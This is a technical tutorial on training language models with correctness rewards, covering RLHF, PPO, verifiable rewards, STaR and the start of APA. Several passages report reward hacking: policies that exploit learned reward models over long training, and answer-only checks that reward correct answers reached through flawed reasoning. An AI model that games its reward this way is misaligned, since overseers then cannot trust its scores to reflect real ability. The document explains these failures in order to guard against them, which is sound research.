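# Finetuning language models on correctness signals with STaR and Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA)

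## Training on correct answers instead of human preferences

Finetuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text from a large body of writing. One kind of finetuning starts from problems with known answers. The model writes solutions, a program checks which ones reach the correct answer, and training makes solutions like those more likely. STaR and APA can both be used to train a model this way.

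In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning before each answer, then trained it to imitate the reasoning that led to correct answers. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed *Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (APA), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, to train models to write what people prefer. APA was not used with a reward for correct answers until 2024, in *Stream of Search (SoS)* by Gandhi, Lee and colleagues. Both methods use terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by collecting rewards, and both are easiest to understand by comparison with the standard way of applying it to language models.

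### A language model as a policy

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. In reinforcement learning the name for a rule of this sort is a *policy*, written π. As Zhu and colleagues set it out, the *state* s is the text so far, the *action* a is the next token, and the new state is simply the old text with that token added to the end. Apart from the sampling of tokens, nothing here is random. The network computes a score q for each token and turns the scores into probabilities:

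$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(q_\theta(s,a'))}$$

The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training changes.

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose the problem is 17 × 6 and the model has so far written "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 =". The policy gives "42" a probability of 0.8 and "48" a probability of 0.2.

A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, here a whole solution ending in 102 or 108. The *reward* is the rollout's score, say 1 if the answer is 102 and 0 otherwise. The main difficulty is that the reward usually comes only once, at the end, so the same number has to be used for every token in a solution that can be thousands of tokens long.

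The *value* of a state, V(s), is the reward that the policy earns on average from there. If solutions that continue with "42" end correctly nine times in ten, and solutions that continue with "48" one time in ten (because a later line sometimes corrects the slip), then the value before the choice is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than this average:

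$$\mathrm{Adv}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where Q(s,a) is the average reward after taking action a. So "42" has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.74 = 0.16, and "48" has one of 0.1 − 0.74 = −0.64. Nobody has the true averages for a real model, so many methods train a second network, the *value network*, to estimate them from partial responses.

*KL divergence* measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For a trained policy π and a fixed *reference policy* π_ref, usually a copy of the model from before the training, it is

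$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero if training changes nothing, and about 0.09 if training moves the two probabilities in the example from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.95 and 0.05.

Finally, training is *on-policy* when the rollouts come from the current policy and *off-policy* when they come from an older or different one. The distinction is a matter of degree. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared an on-policy method that drew 1,024 fresh rollouts at a time with a form of expert iteration, the family of methods that includes STaR. Expert iteration samples solutions, trains the model to imitate the good ones, and repeats. The version in this comparison sampled 96 solutions to every training question before making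 any update, so a whole round of training used text from a single earlier policy.

### The standard pipeline: RLHF

Most requests people make of a language model have no answer key. No program can tell a good story about a frog from a dull one, but a person can read two and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a reward from such choices. The usual three-step pipeline follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

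Training begins with supervised finetuning. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, which came from the contractors or from customers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses. The resulting model already answers in roughly the right manner, and a fixed copy of it later serves as the reference policy.

Next comes the reward model. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, and on these the researchers trained a network that reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, r(x,y). Its loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

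$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here y_w is the response that the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability, so a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose choices were not in their training data about 70% of the time.

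In the last step the policy writes responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update rule called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy so that high scores become more common. PPO is older than its use on language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. Its clipped loss is

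$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{PPO}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \min\Big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\Big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

D is the batch of rollouts, split into states and tokens, and Â is the estimated advantage. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old, the policy that produced the batch. PPO needs this ratio because it takes several training steps on each batch, and after the first step the current policy differs slightly from π_old.

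Clipping stops those steps from going too far. Suppose ε is 0.2, a common choice. The token "42" from the example has a probability of 0.8 and a positive advantage, so raising its probability reduces the loss on this batch, but only until the probability reaches 0.96, which is a ratio of 1.2. The token "48" has a negative advantage, so lowering its probability from 0.2 reduces the loss only until the probability reaches 0.16. The minimum in the formula handles updates that have moved a token's probability the wrong way. If the probability of "48" has risen to 0.3, the unclipped term is smaller than the clipped one, so the minimum selects it and training still pushes the probability back down.

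Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, but with no clipping or penalty it averaged −0.39, which is worse than a random policy.

RLHF adds a second restraint, for a different reason. The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a policy under enough training pressure will find responses that score well and read badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, token by token. Over a whole response it amounts to

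$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL penalty subtracts about 2.3β from the reward of a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. This limits how far the policy drifts from the reference over the whole run, whereas clipping limits how far it moves within one batch. With clipping alone, the policy could still end up far from the reference after many batches.

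All this takes four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network.

### Replacing the reward model with a check

Answers to arithmetic problems can be checked directly, so training on them requires neither a reward model nor the human comparisons used to train one. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of models, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. A response earns a fixed reward if the function finds it correct and 0 otherwise, and PPO trains the model on these rewards. The report calls this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) and cites STaR as one of its forerunners.

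The simplest check is answer matching, in which a program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the known one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes requiring the model to put its answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that the program can extract it reliably. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that matching can still reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. For example, a program that compares characters will reject 0.5 if the key has 1/2, so modern systems often simplify expressions symbolically before comparing them.

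For code, the check is a set of unit tests. The checker runs the program on prepared inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones, so a program that fails only on other inputs still passes.

Proof checkers are the strictest of the three. Systems such as Lean and Isabelle accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, and the verifier for the programming language Dafny similarly checks programs against a written specification. One training run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) made about 200,000 calls to the Dafny verifier. The reward on held-out problems rose sharply to a peak of 0.581, and then the training and held-out curves diverged. Even a strict checker does not prevent overfitting to the training problems, and the paper does not treat the higher reward as proof of greater ability.

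*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a deterministic check eliminates reward-model error, and that the only remaining failure is a solution that passes without being genuinely correct. That is fair, but many flawed solutions can pass, because answer matching and unit tests check only the result. Zelikman and colleagues give an example from their own training, in which the model is asked where a small dog is likely to be barking, given that a squirrel has run up to its home. The model's reasoning is "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". STaR would train on this reasoning because the answer is correct, even though the reasoning doesn't support it.

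Proof checkers are a partial exception because they check the steps themselves, but the formal statement may still not capture the intended problem.

There is also a case for leaving the reasoning unconstrained. DeepSeek's researchers did so because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might keep a model from finding better ones. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that solutions grew longer during training and came to include re-checking and alternative approaches, though the reward covered only the answer and the format. Checking only the answer can therefore reward new methods as well as bad arguments, without distinguishing between them.

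Many tasks are harder to check than arithmetic but less subjective than storytelling. For these, some researchers use what *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls semi-verifiable rewards. Each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, a language model judges whether the response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted sum of its verdicts. The criteria are explicit, but the reward again depends on a network's judgement and is affected by its errors.

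### Where the reward comes from and how the model changes

An update rule takes in rollouts and numbers. Nothing in PPO's loss depends on whether a number came from a network trained on human preferences or from a program that compared two integers. The source of the reward and the update rule are therefore separate choices, and researchers have tried every combination here:

| Update rule | Reward from a learned model | Reward from a check |
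|---|---|---|
| Imitate the best rollouts | ReST and similar methods, which Havrilla and colleagues class as expert iteration | STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) |
| PPO | InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | *Tulu 3* |
| APA | Original APA experiments (Zhu and colleagues) | Countdown, a number puzzle (Gandhi and colleagues, who also rewarded length) |

STaR used correctness from the start. APA was introduced as a replacement for PPO in RLHF, where the reward comes from human preferences. Zhu and colleagues justify keeping the policy near its starting point partly by the flaws of reward models. This reason is much weaker when answers can be checked reliably. *DeepSeek-R1*, for instance, kept a KL penalty in its correctness training but set its weight at only 0.001, and replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps.

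Havrilla and colleagues tested how much the source of the reward matters by varying it while holding the task fixed. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that, after supervised finetuning, solved 41% of the test problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Expert iteration raised this to 48%, whether the reward came from checking the answer or from a network trained to predict correctness. PPO reached 44% with the answer check and 46% with the network. The differences are small, but both rewards were based on correctness, so the experiment does not test human preferences.

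*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closer to doing that. In its experiments, training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics with a check. This counts against the view that mathematical skill has to come from checked mathematics. Gains in open-ended writing required a reward model, and training with a check levelled off whatever the prompts were. However, the runs were short, at 20 to 27 GPU-hours each, and the case against reward models is mostly about long runs. DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural reward models for reasoning because they had seen large-scale training exploit them. Both observations could well be true, since a reward model may work well for a while and then fail as training continues.

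### Correctness rewards in 2025 and 2026

Laboratories that publish their methods now routinely use correctness rewards, at least for reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1* is the best-known case. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipped supervised finetuning and trained for 10,400 steps on two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

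The update rule was GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which keeps PPO's clipping but needs no value network. It samples a group of rollouts for each question (16 here) and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and only correctness counts, each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists open projects that aimed to reproduce the result, and most of the projects in its table also pair GRPO with an accuracy reward.

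Human preferences are still used in training, but in a narrower role. DeepSeek-R1's second stage of reinforcement learning used checks for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. Preference rewards were used only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit them.

Two reports from early 2026 describe similar mixtures. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) separates training with verifiable rewards from training with preference-type rewards. For verifiable rewards, it uses rule-based checkers in logic, code and instruction following, and a model in science and mathematics. The model beat a standard rule-based checker by 2.0% on average in those two subjects. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with two kinds of learned reward in its general training stage, on the grounds that rules are precise but cover only what can be written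 as a deterministic rule.

These pipelines also use STaR's basic method. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 went through rejection sampling and supervised finetuning, in which the researchers sampled responses, kept the good ones and trained the model to imitate them.

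## How to run STaR

STaR needs a pretrained language model, a large set of problems with known answers, and about ten worked examples. Only the worked examples contain *rationales* (the reasoning that comes before an answer) written by a person. In 2022 the usual alternatives were to pay people to write thousands of rationales or to use prompting alone, which generally gave worse results than finetuning a model on answers without rationales.

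### The algorithm

Call the original model M. The first round starts with a copy of it, M₀. Round n of the procedure that Zelikman and colleagues describe goes as follows:

1. Place the worked examples, each with a question, a rationale and an answer, in front of every training problem.
2. Have the current model, Mₙ₋₁, write one rationale and one answer for each problem.
3. Keep the rationales that end in the known answer and discard the rest.
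4. For each problem that the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write a new rationale. Keep this one if it ends in the correct answer.
5. Delete the hints, so that every kept example consists of a question, a rationale and an answer.
6. Finetune the original model M on all the kept examples. The result is Mₙ.
7. Begin the next round with Mₙ, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

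Steps 4 and 5 are *rationalization*. Without them, problems that the model never solves never enter the training data, and the model stops improving once it can't solve any new ones. One hinted prompt contains the question of where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "CORRECT" next to the option "grocery cart". The worked rationale below it is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout. After a few examples like this, the model writes a similar justification for whichever option is marked in a new question. The mark is then removed, so the example looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.

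Training in step 6 is short at first. Zelikman and colleagues took 40 gradient steps in the first round and 20% more in each later one, or about 200 steps in the tenth round. They found that training slowly at the beginning led to better final models.

### The link to policy gradients

STaR looks like ordinary supervised finetuning with a filter in front of it, but it also approximates a standard reinforcement learning method. Let x be a problem, y a complete response (rationale and answer), and r(x,y) a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The number of training problems that the policy solves on average is

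$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[r(x_i,y)\big]$$

A policy gradient method changes θ in the direction that raises J fastest. The expectation is a sum over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability, and only the probabilities depend on θ. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \sum_y r(x_i,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x_i) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[r(x_i,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_i)\big]$$

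We can estimate the last expression by sampling responses. Every wrong response has a reward of 0, so it contributes nothing. Every correct response contributes ∇log π of its own text, which is the direction that supervised finetuning follows to make a model imitate that text. So discarding the wrong responses and finetuning on the rest is a policy gradient step.

Unlike a policy gradient method, which samples attempts at random, STaR uses *greedy decoding*, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so each problem gets one fixed response. Suppose a model would solve a problem in 40% of sampled attempts, but its greedy attempt is wrong. A policy gradient method would learn from the correct samples, while STaR would learn nothing from that problem without a hint.

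STaR also takes many gradient steps on one batch, so after the first step the model being trained differs from the one that generated the responses. PPO corrects for this mismatch with the ratio ρ and clipping, but STaR has no such correction. Restarting increases the mismatch, because from the second round on, the responses come from Mₙ₋₁ while training starts from M.

Finally, the hinted rationales come from a different distribution because the model generates them with the answer in its prompt. Zelikman and colleagues suggest viewing them as off-policy samples. A proper off-policy estimate would give less weight to rationales that the model would rarely generate without the hint, but STaR gives them all full weight.

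A second derivation makes the many steps on old text look less like a shortcut. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, present a variant of STaR called ReST-EM as a case of expectation-maximization, a general statistical method that alternates between two steps. For any distribution q that contains only correct responses to x, the probability of solving x satisfies

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;\geq\; -\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

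Neither of the two steps can lower the bound. The first step holds θ fixed and chooses the q that maximizes the right-hand side. That q is the policy's distribution with the wrong responses removed, which is what sampling and filtering produce. The second step holds q fixed and changes θ to bring the policy as close to q as possible, by finetuning on the kept responses.

On this view, training at length on a fixed batch carries out the second step properly. If training always found the best θ, the starting point of the finetuning would not matter. However, the guarantee assumes unlimited samples and complete optimization, and it covers only the training problems. On APPS, a set of programming problems, Singh and colleagues saw test accuracy fall in the second round while training accuracy kept rising.

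### The 2022 experiments

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. Their main tests were GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Method (all with GPT-J) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples, answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Prompting with examples that include rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
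| Finetuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing scores 20%, while people score about 89%. STaR without rationalization beat finetuning on answers by almost nine points, though it trained on only 70% of the questions. With rationalization, it nearly matched GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, which scored 73.0% after finetuning on answers. STaR's scores are slightly inflated because the researchers ran it until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result.

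They also checked whether the rationales themselves had improved. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the prompted one. They also preferred STaR's rationales to human-written ones from an existing dataset. Zelikman and colleagues took this as a sign that good rationales are hard to get from people, not as evidence of human-level reasoning.

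On GSM8K, STaR nearly doubled a very low score. Rationalization contributed little. It added only 0.5% of the training problems and, after ten additional rounds, raised the score by 0.6 points, or about eight test problems.

These figures are now outdated. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) ran the original algorithm on Qwen 2.5 3B, which is half the size of GPT-J, and reached 76.0% on GSM8K. Most of the difference between 10.7% and 76.0% must come from better pretraining.

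The third task was adding two numbers of up to five digits, with the working written out column by column. STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without working. With prompting alone, the model solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums. After one round with rationalization it solved 32%, and it went on to learn several lengths at once. Without rationalization, it hardly improved on sums of one length until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

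### What the model must already be able to do

If the first round produces no correct answers, there is nothing to train on. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, a smaller and older model, could not get started even on addition. They say the model's prompted accuracy must be above chance.

The starting accuracy need not be high, since GPT-J started from 3.1% on GSM8K. But it is hard to predict whether a model will improve. Koh and colleagues could not get Llama 3.2 3B to improve on GSM8K with any version of STaR they tried, although the similarly sized Qwen model improved readily. They concluded that success depends on how hard the task is for the base model.

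The usual remedy is to start with supervised finetuning on solutions written by people or a stronger model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this stage essential when a model is unfamiliar with the task or cannot efficiently produce enough correct samples.

A task's answers can also be too easy to guess. On yes-or-no questions, about half of random guesses pass the filter, so it keeps many poor rationales.

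### The choices within the recipe

Zelikman and colleagues restart from M in every round to avoid overfitting, but researchers have since disagreed about whether this is right. Koh and colleagues compared restarting with *accumulating*, in which each round continues from the previous round's model. Accumulating raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0% and used 16% less compute. Much of the gain came from CLadder, a causal reasoning benchmark, where accuracy rose from 53.4% to 94.2%. The average gain over the other five main benchmarks was about two points.

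Singh and colleagues instead measured how well the model does on tasks outside the training set. When they trained on APPS, both approaches gave similar results on APPS itself, but restarting gave substantially better results on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Together, the two findings suggest that accumulating is better for a model with a single task, and restarting for one that has to stay generally useful.

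These methods can also be combined. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean for their theorem-proving system BFS-Prover-V2, accumulating training data until progress stalled. They then had the current model solve all the earlier problems again, often with shorter proofs, and trained a fresh copy of a general pretrained model on a strict selection of the new proofs. Accuracy dropped at first and then passed its old peak.

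The next choice is the sampling temperature, a number that divides the scores q before they become probabilities. At a temperature of 0.7, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.88 and 0.12. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and so might solve more problems, which would make it an alternative to rationalization.

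Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and got worse models than with greedy decoding and no rationalization. Sampling at these temperatures produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and on addition the written steps eventually became meaningless. Drawing ten samples also took about ten times as long as drawing one.

However, nearly all later versions sample at a temperature of 0.7 or above, probably because they use stronger models. When sampling led GPT-J away from its most probable text, the result was usually a mistake, whereas a stronger model has several good ways to solve the same problem. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is some reason to start with greedy decoding when the model is weak.

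The worked examples can stay in the prompt or be dropped after the first round. Keeping them in the finetuning text raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 60.9% to 68.8% without rationalization and from 69.9% to 72.5% with it. Keeping them during sampling stops the style of the rationales from drifting from the originals. Dropping them shortens the prompts and speeds up sampling, but a model that trains for long without them gradually gets worse at rationalization.

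Later papers have dropped or limited rationalization. Singh and colleagues left it out because in preliminary experiments it produced many more solutions that reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Koh and colleagues left it out for mathematics, where it clearly lowered accuracy, but kept it for their other datasets.

During rationalization, the model sees the correct answer and can write it at the end of any argument. This matters less for addition, where wrong working seldom leads to the right sum. Rationalization therefore makes most sense when the steps nearly determine the answer and the model solves too few problems on its own. CommonsenseQA does not fit this rule well, because rationalization added 3.7 points there even though the link between reasoning and answer is loose.

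### Many samples for each problem

STaR belongs to the expert iteration family, named after a 2017 method for training programs to play board games. In that method, a slow search procedure, called the expert, finds better moves than the policy would choose alone. The policy learns to imitate those moves, and the search starts again from the improved policy. STaR uses an answer key in place of the expert. Most later versions keep the answer key but replace greedy decoding with many random samples, which is the simplest kind of search.

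*Rejection-sampling finetuning* (RFT) does this in a single round. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2023) sampled 100 solutions per GSM8K problem from models already finetuned on human solutions. It removed solutions with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. It then added these to the human solutions and finetuned the pretrained model on the combined set.

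The four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters gained between 4.8 and 6.1 points. The 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing, seemingly because its solutions varied too little. It solved the training problems 89 times out of 100, but those solutions contained only 2.8 distinct lists of equations per problem, compared with about 5.2 for the smaller models. Variety seems to matter more than quantity. Pooling solutions from several models helped further. LLaMA 7B scored 35.9% after ordinary finetuning, 41.7% with its own samples, and 49.3% with pooled ones.

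ReST-EM repeats the cycle of sampling and finetuning. In each round, Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 on APPS, then finetuned the base model on at most ten correct solutions per problem. The cap stops easy problems from crowding out hard ones. Without it, a problem solved in 30 of 32 samples would supply fifteen times as many examples as one solved in two, instead of five times as many.

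Their models were versions of Google's PaLM 2. On MATH, the small version gained 5.9 points and the large one 6.3, whereas in the RFT experiments bigger models had gained less than smaller ones. MATH is much harder than GSM8K, so even the large model probably had more left to learn.

The model's own solutions were also better training data than human ones. Singh and colleagues finetuned one copy of the model on a human solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions, and another copy on a model-written solution to each. The second copy did better. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself.

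Running more rounds of STaR helps somewhat. One round with three times as many samples gave 40.3% on MATH, while two ordinary rounds gave 41.0% and three gave 41.9%. The differences are small, and the researchers ran the experiment only once.

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on puzzles about filtering and transforming ranges of integers. The base model solved 67.3% of the test puzzles. After one round of RFT, it solved between 65.9% and 69.6%, depending on the training problems, and after three rounds it solved 70.1%. GRPO reached 77.8% when trained on the same problems as the three-round version.

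RFT did poorly here, but the experiment used at most 100 training problems and did not cap the number of solutions per problem. In the mixed-difficulty set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 solutions that passed the filter came from them. GRPO made most of its gains on hard problems, so a cap might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

### Choosing which problems to attempt

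A cap limits the imbalance between easy and hard problems but does not remove it. When Koh and colleagues ran STaR for ten rounds on a set of science questions, easy questions entered the training data 10 to 13 times and hard ones once or twice. Of the problems in the most-trained quarter, 91% were still in that quarter three rounds later.

AdaSTaR, a version of STaR, records the round in which the model last attempted each problem and the share of its attempts in that round that were correct. It puts the problems attempted longest ago at the front of a queue and breaks ties by putting those with the lowest success rate first. The model works through the queue only until it has enough correct solutions for the round, so it doesn't have to attempt every problem and throw away the surplus.

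A queue like this gives a weak model too many hard problems, so AdaSTaR moves only some of the attempted problems to the back. If the model attempted m problems in a round and its training accuracy was α, the first mα² go to the back, and the rest keep their places and come up again in the next round. With 400 attempts and an accuracy of 0.5, 100 problems go to the back, generally the harder ones, and the other 300 repeat. At an accuracy of 0.9, 324 go to the back, so the model repeats fewer easy problems as it improves.

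AdaSTaR had the best accuracy on all six main benchmarks (tied on GSM8K) and used 58.6% less compute on average than the most accurate alternative. Without the correction, its average accuracy fell from 77.8% to 68.3%, which is worse than STaR with accumulation and no queue (75.9%). As with restarting, CLadder accounts for most of the drop.

A simpler approach is to select problems once, before training. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), which trains models for robots and other physical agents, samples several answers to each problem. It keeps the problems that the model solves only some of the time, adds a limited share of those it always solves, and drops those it never solves. Chaudhry tested a similar selection and found no benefit. RFT scored 66.9% with the selected problems and 69.6% with the full mixture. This may be partly because the selection removed useful problems. It dropped 27, including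 20 that the model had failed in all eight trial attempts, but the model solved at least 15 of those 20 when RFT made 192 attempts at each problem. So far, there is better evidence for adjusting the selection as the model improves than for selecting once, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

### Where the method is used in 2025 and 2026

Few labs now use STaR alone. Its basic step, finetuning on samples that pass a check, is usually one of several training stages, and the samples often come from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

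According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek finetuned R1 between its two main rounds of reinforcement learning on about 600,000 reasoning samples, all with correct answers, and about 200,000 other samples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that this finetuning restarted from the base model, as STaR does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the same recipe.

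*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) justifies this arrangement by arguing that reinforcement learning sharpens reasoning but is an inefficient way to extend it to a wide range of questions. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, its model wrote four solutions to each question in a large pool. A filter that included a correctness check left about a million examples, which were used to train a fresh copy of the pretrained model. That copy then went through a second stage of reinforcement learning.

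*Step 3.5 Flash* uses the step to combine several models. It first trains separate experts with reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematics and code. The experts write solutions, rejection sampling removes those with faults such as mixed languages or needlessly long reasoning, and a single new model trains on the rest. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) feeds successful attempts from early reinforcement learning runs back into the supervised finetuning data.

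The same filter is common in training agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. *Marathoner* (2026) ran the large model Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks in three software environments and trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on 40,820 successful runs. This is distillation, since the student learns from a stronger teacher instead of from its own outputs.

Discarding every failed run is wasteful when the tasks are so hard that most runs fail. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) instead used another language model to judge each step of the failed runs. It kept the bad steps in the text as context but trained the model only on the good ones, so the model saw how to recover from errors without learning to make them. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, this raised the share of solved tasks by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% when failed runs were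 discarded.

Full expert iteration remains the main training method in formal proof. Xin and colleagues ran about ten million proof searches per round over roughly three million problems and checked the proofs with Lean. They also returned to the original idea of using a search procedure as the expert, with a tree search that explores the most promising partial proofs first. Together with a second model that broke theorems into smaller goals, their model solved 95.1% of miniF2F, a standard set of formal competition problems.

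Some recent pipelines combine experts using other methods instead of filtering. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses on-policy distillation, in which the new model generates its own text and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the experts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) merges the experts' parameters directly.

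## How to run APA

APA trains on every rollout, correct or not, and sets a target probability for each token. The target is above the token's original probability if the token turned out better than expected, and below it if the token turned out worse. Training then moves the policy toward these targets. STaR, by contrast, discards wrong solutions and trains equally on every token of the correct ones.

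### The target

Zhu and colleagues begin with one state s and ask which policy makes this quantity largest:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\mathrm{Adv}^{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}(s,a)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here π_init, the reference policy, is the model before this stage of training. The advantages come from rollouts of π_old, the policy at the start of the current round. λ controls how strongly APA penalizes moving away from π_init.

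Without the KL term, the best policy would always choose the token with the highest advantage. To find the best compromise, treat each token's probability as a free variable, require the probabilities to sum to 1, and set the derivatives to zero. The result is that

$$\mathrm{Adv}(s,a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(a \mid s)} = c(s)$$

where c(s) is the same for every token. At that point, shifting a little probability from one token to another gains nothing. Solving for π gives the target policy:

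$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Adv}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi_{\mathrm{init}}(a' \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Adv}(s,a')}{\lambda}\right)$$

The normalizer Z(s) makes the target probabilities sum to 1. Computing it requires the advantage of every possible next token, about 50,000 for a language model. At each step, a rollout gives an advantage estimate only for the sampled token. APA therefore sets Z(s) to 1, and the target becomes the original probability multiplied by exp(Adv/λ).

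Suppose a token has an original probability of 0.20. Its target depends on its advantage and on λ:

| Advantage | Target at λ = 0.1 | Target at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

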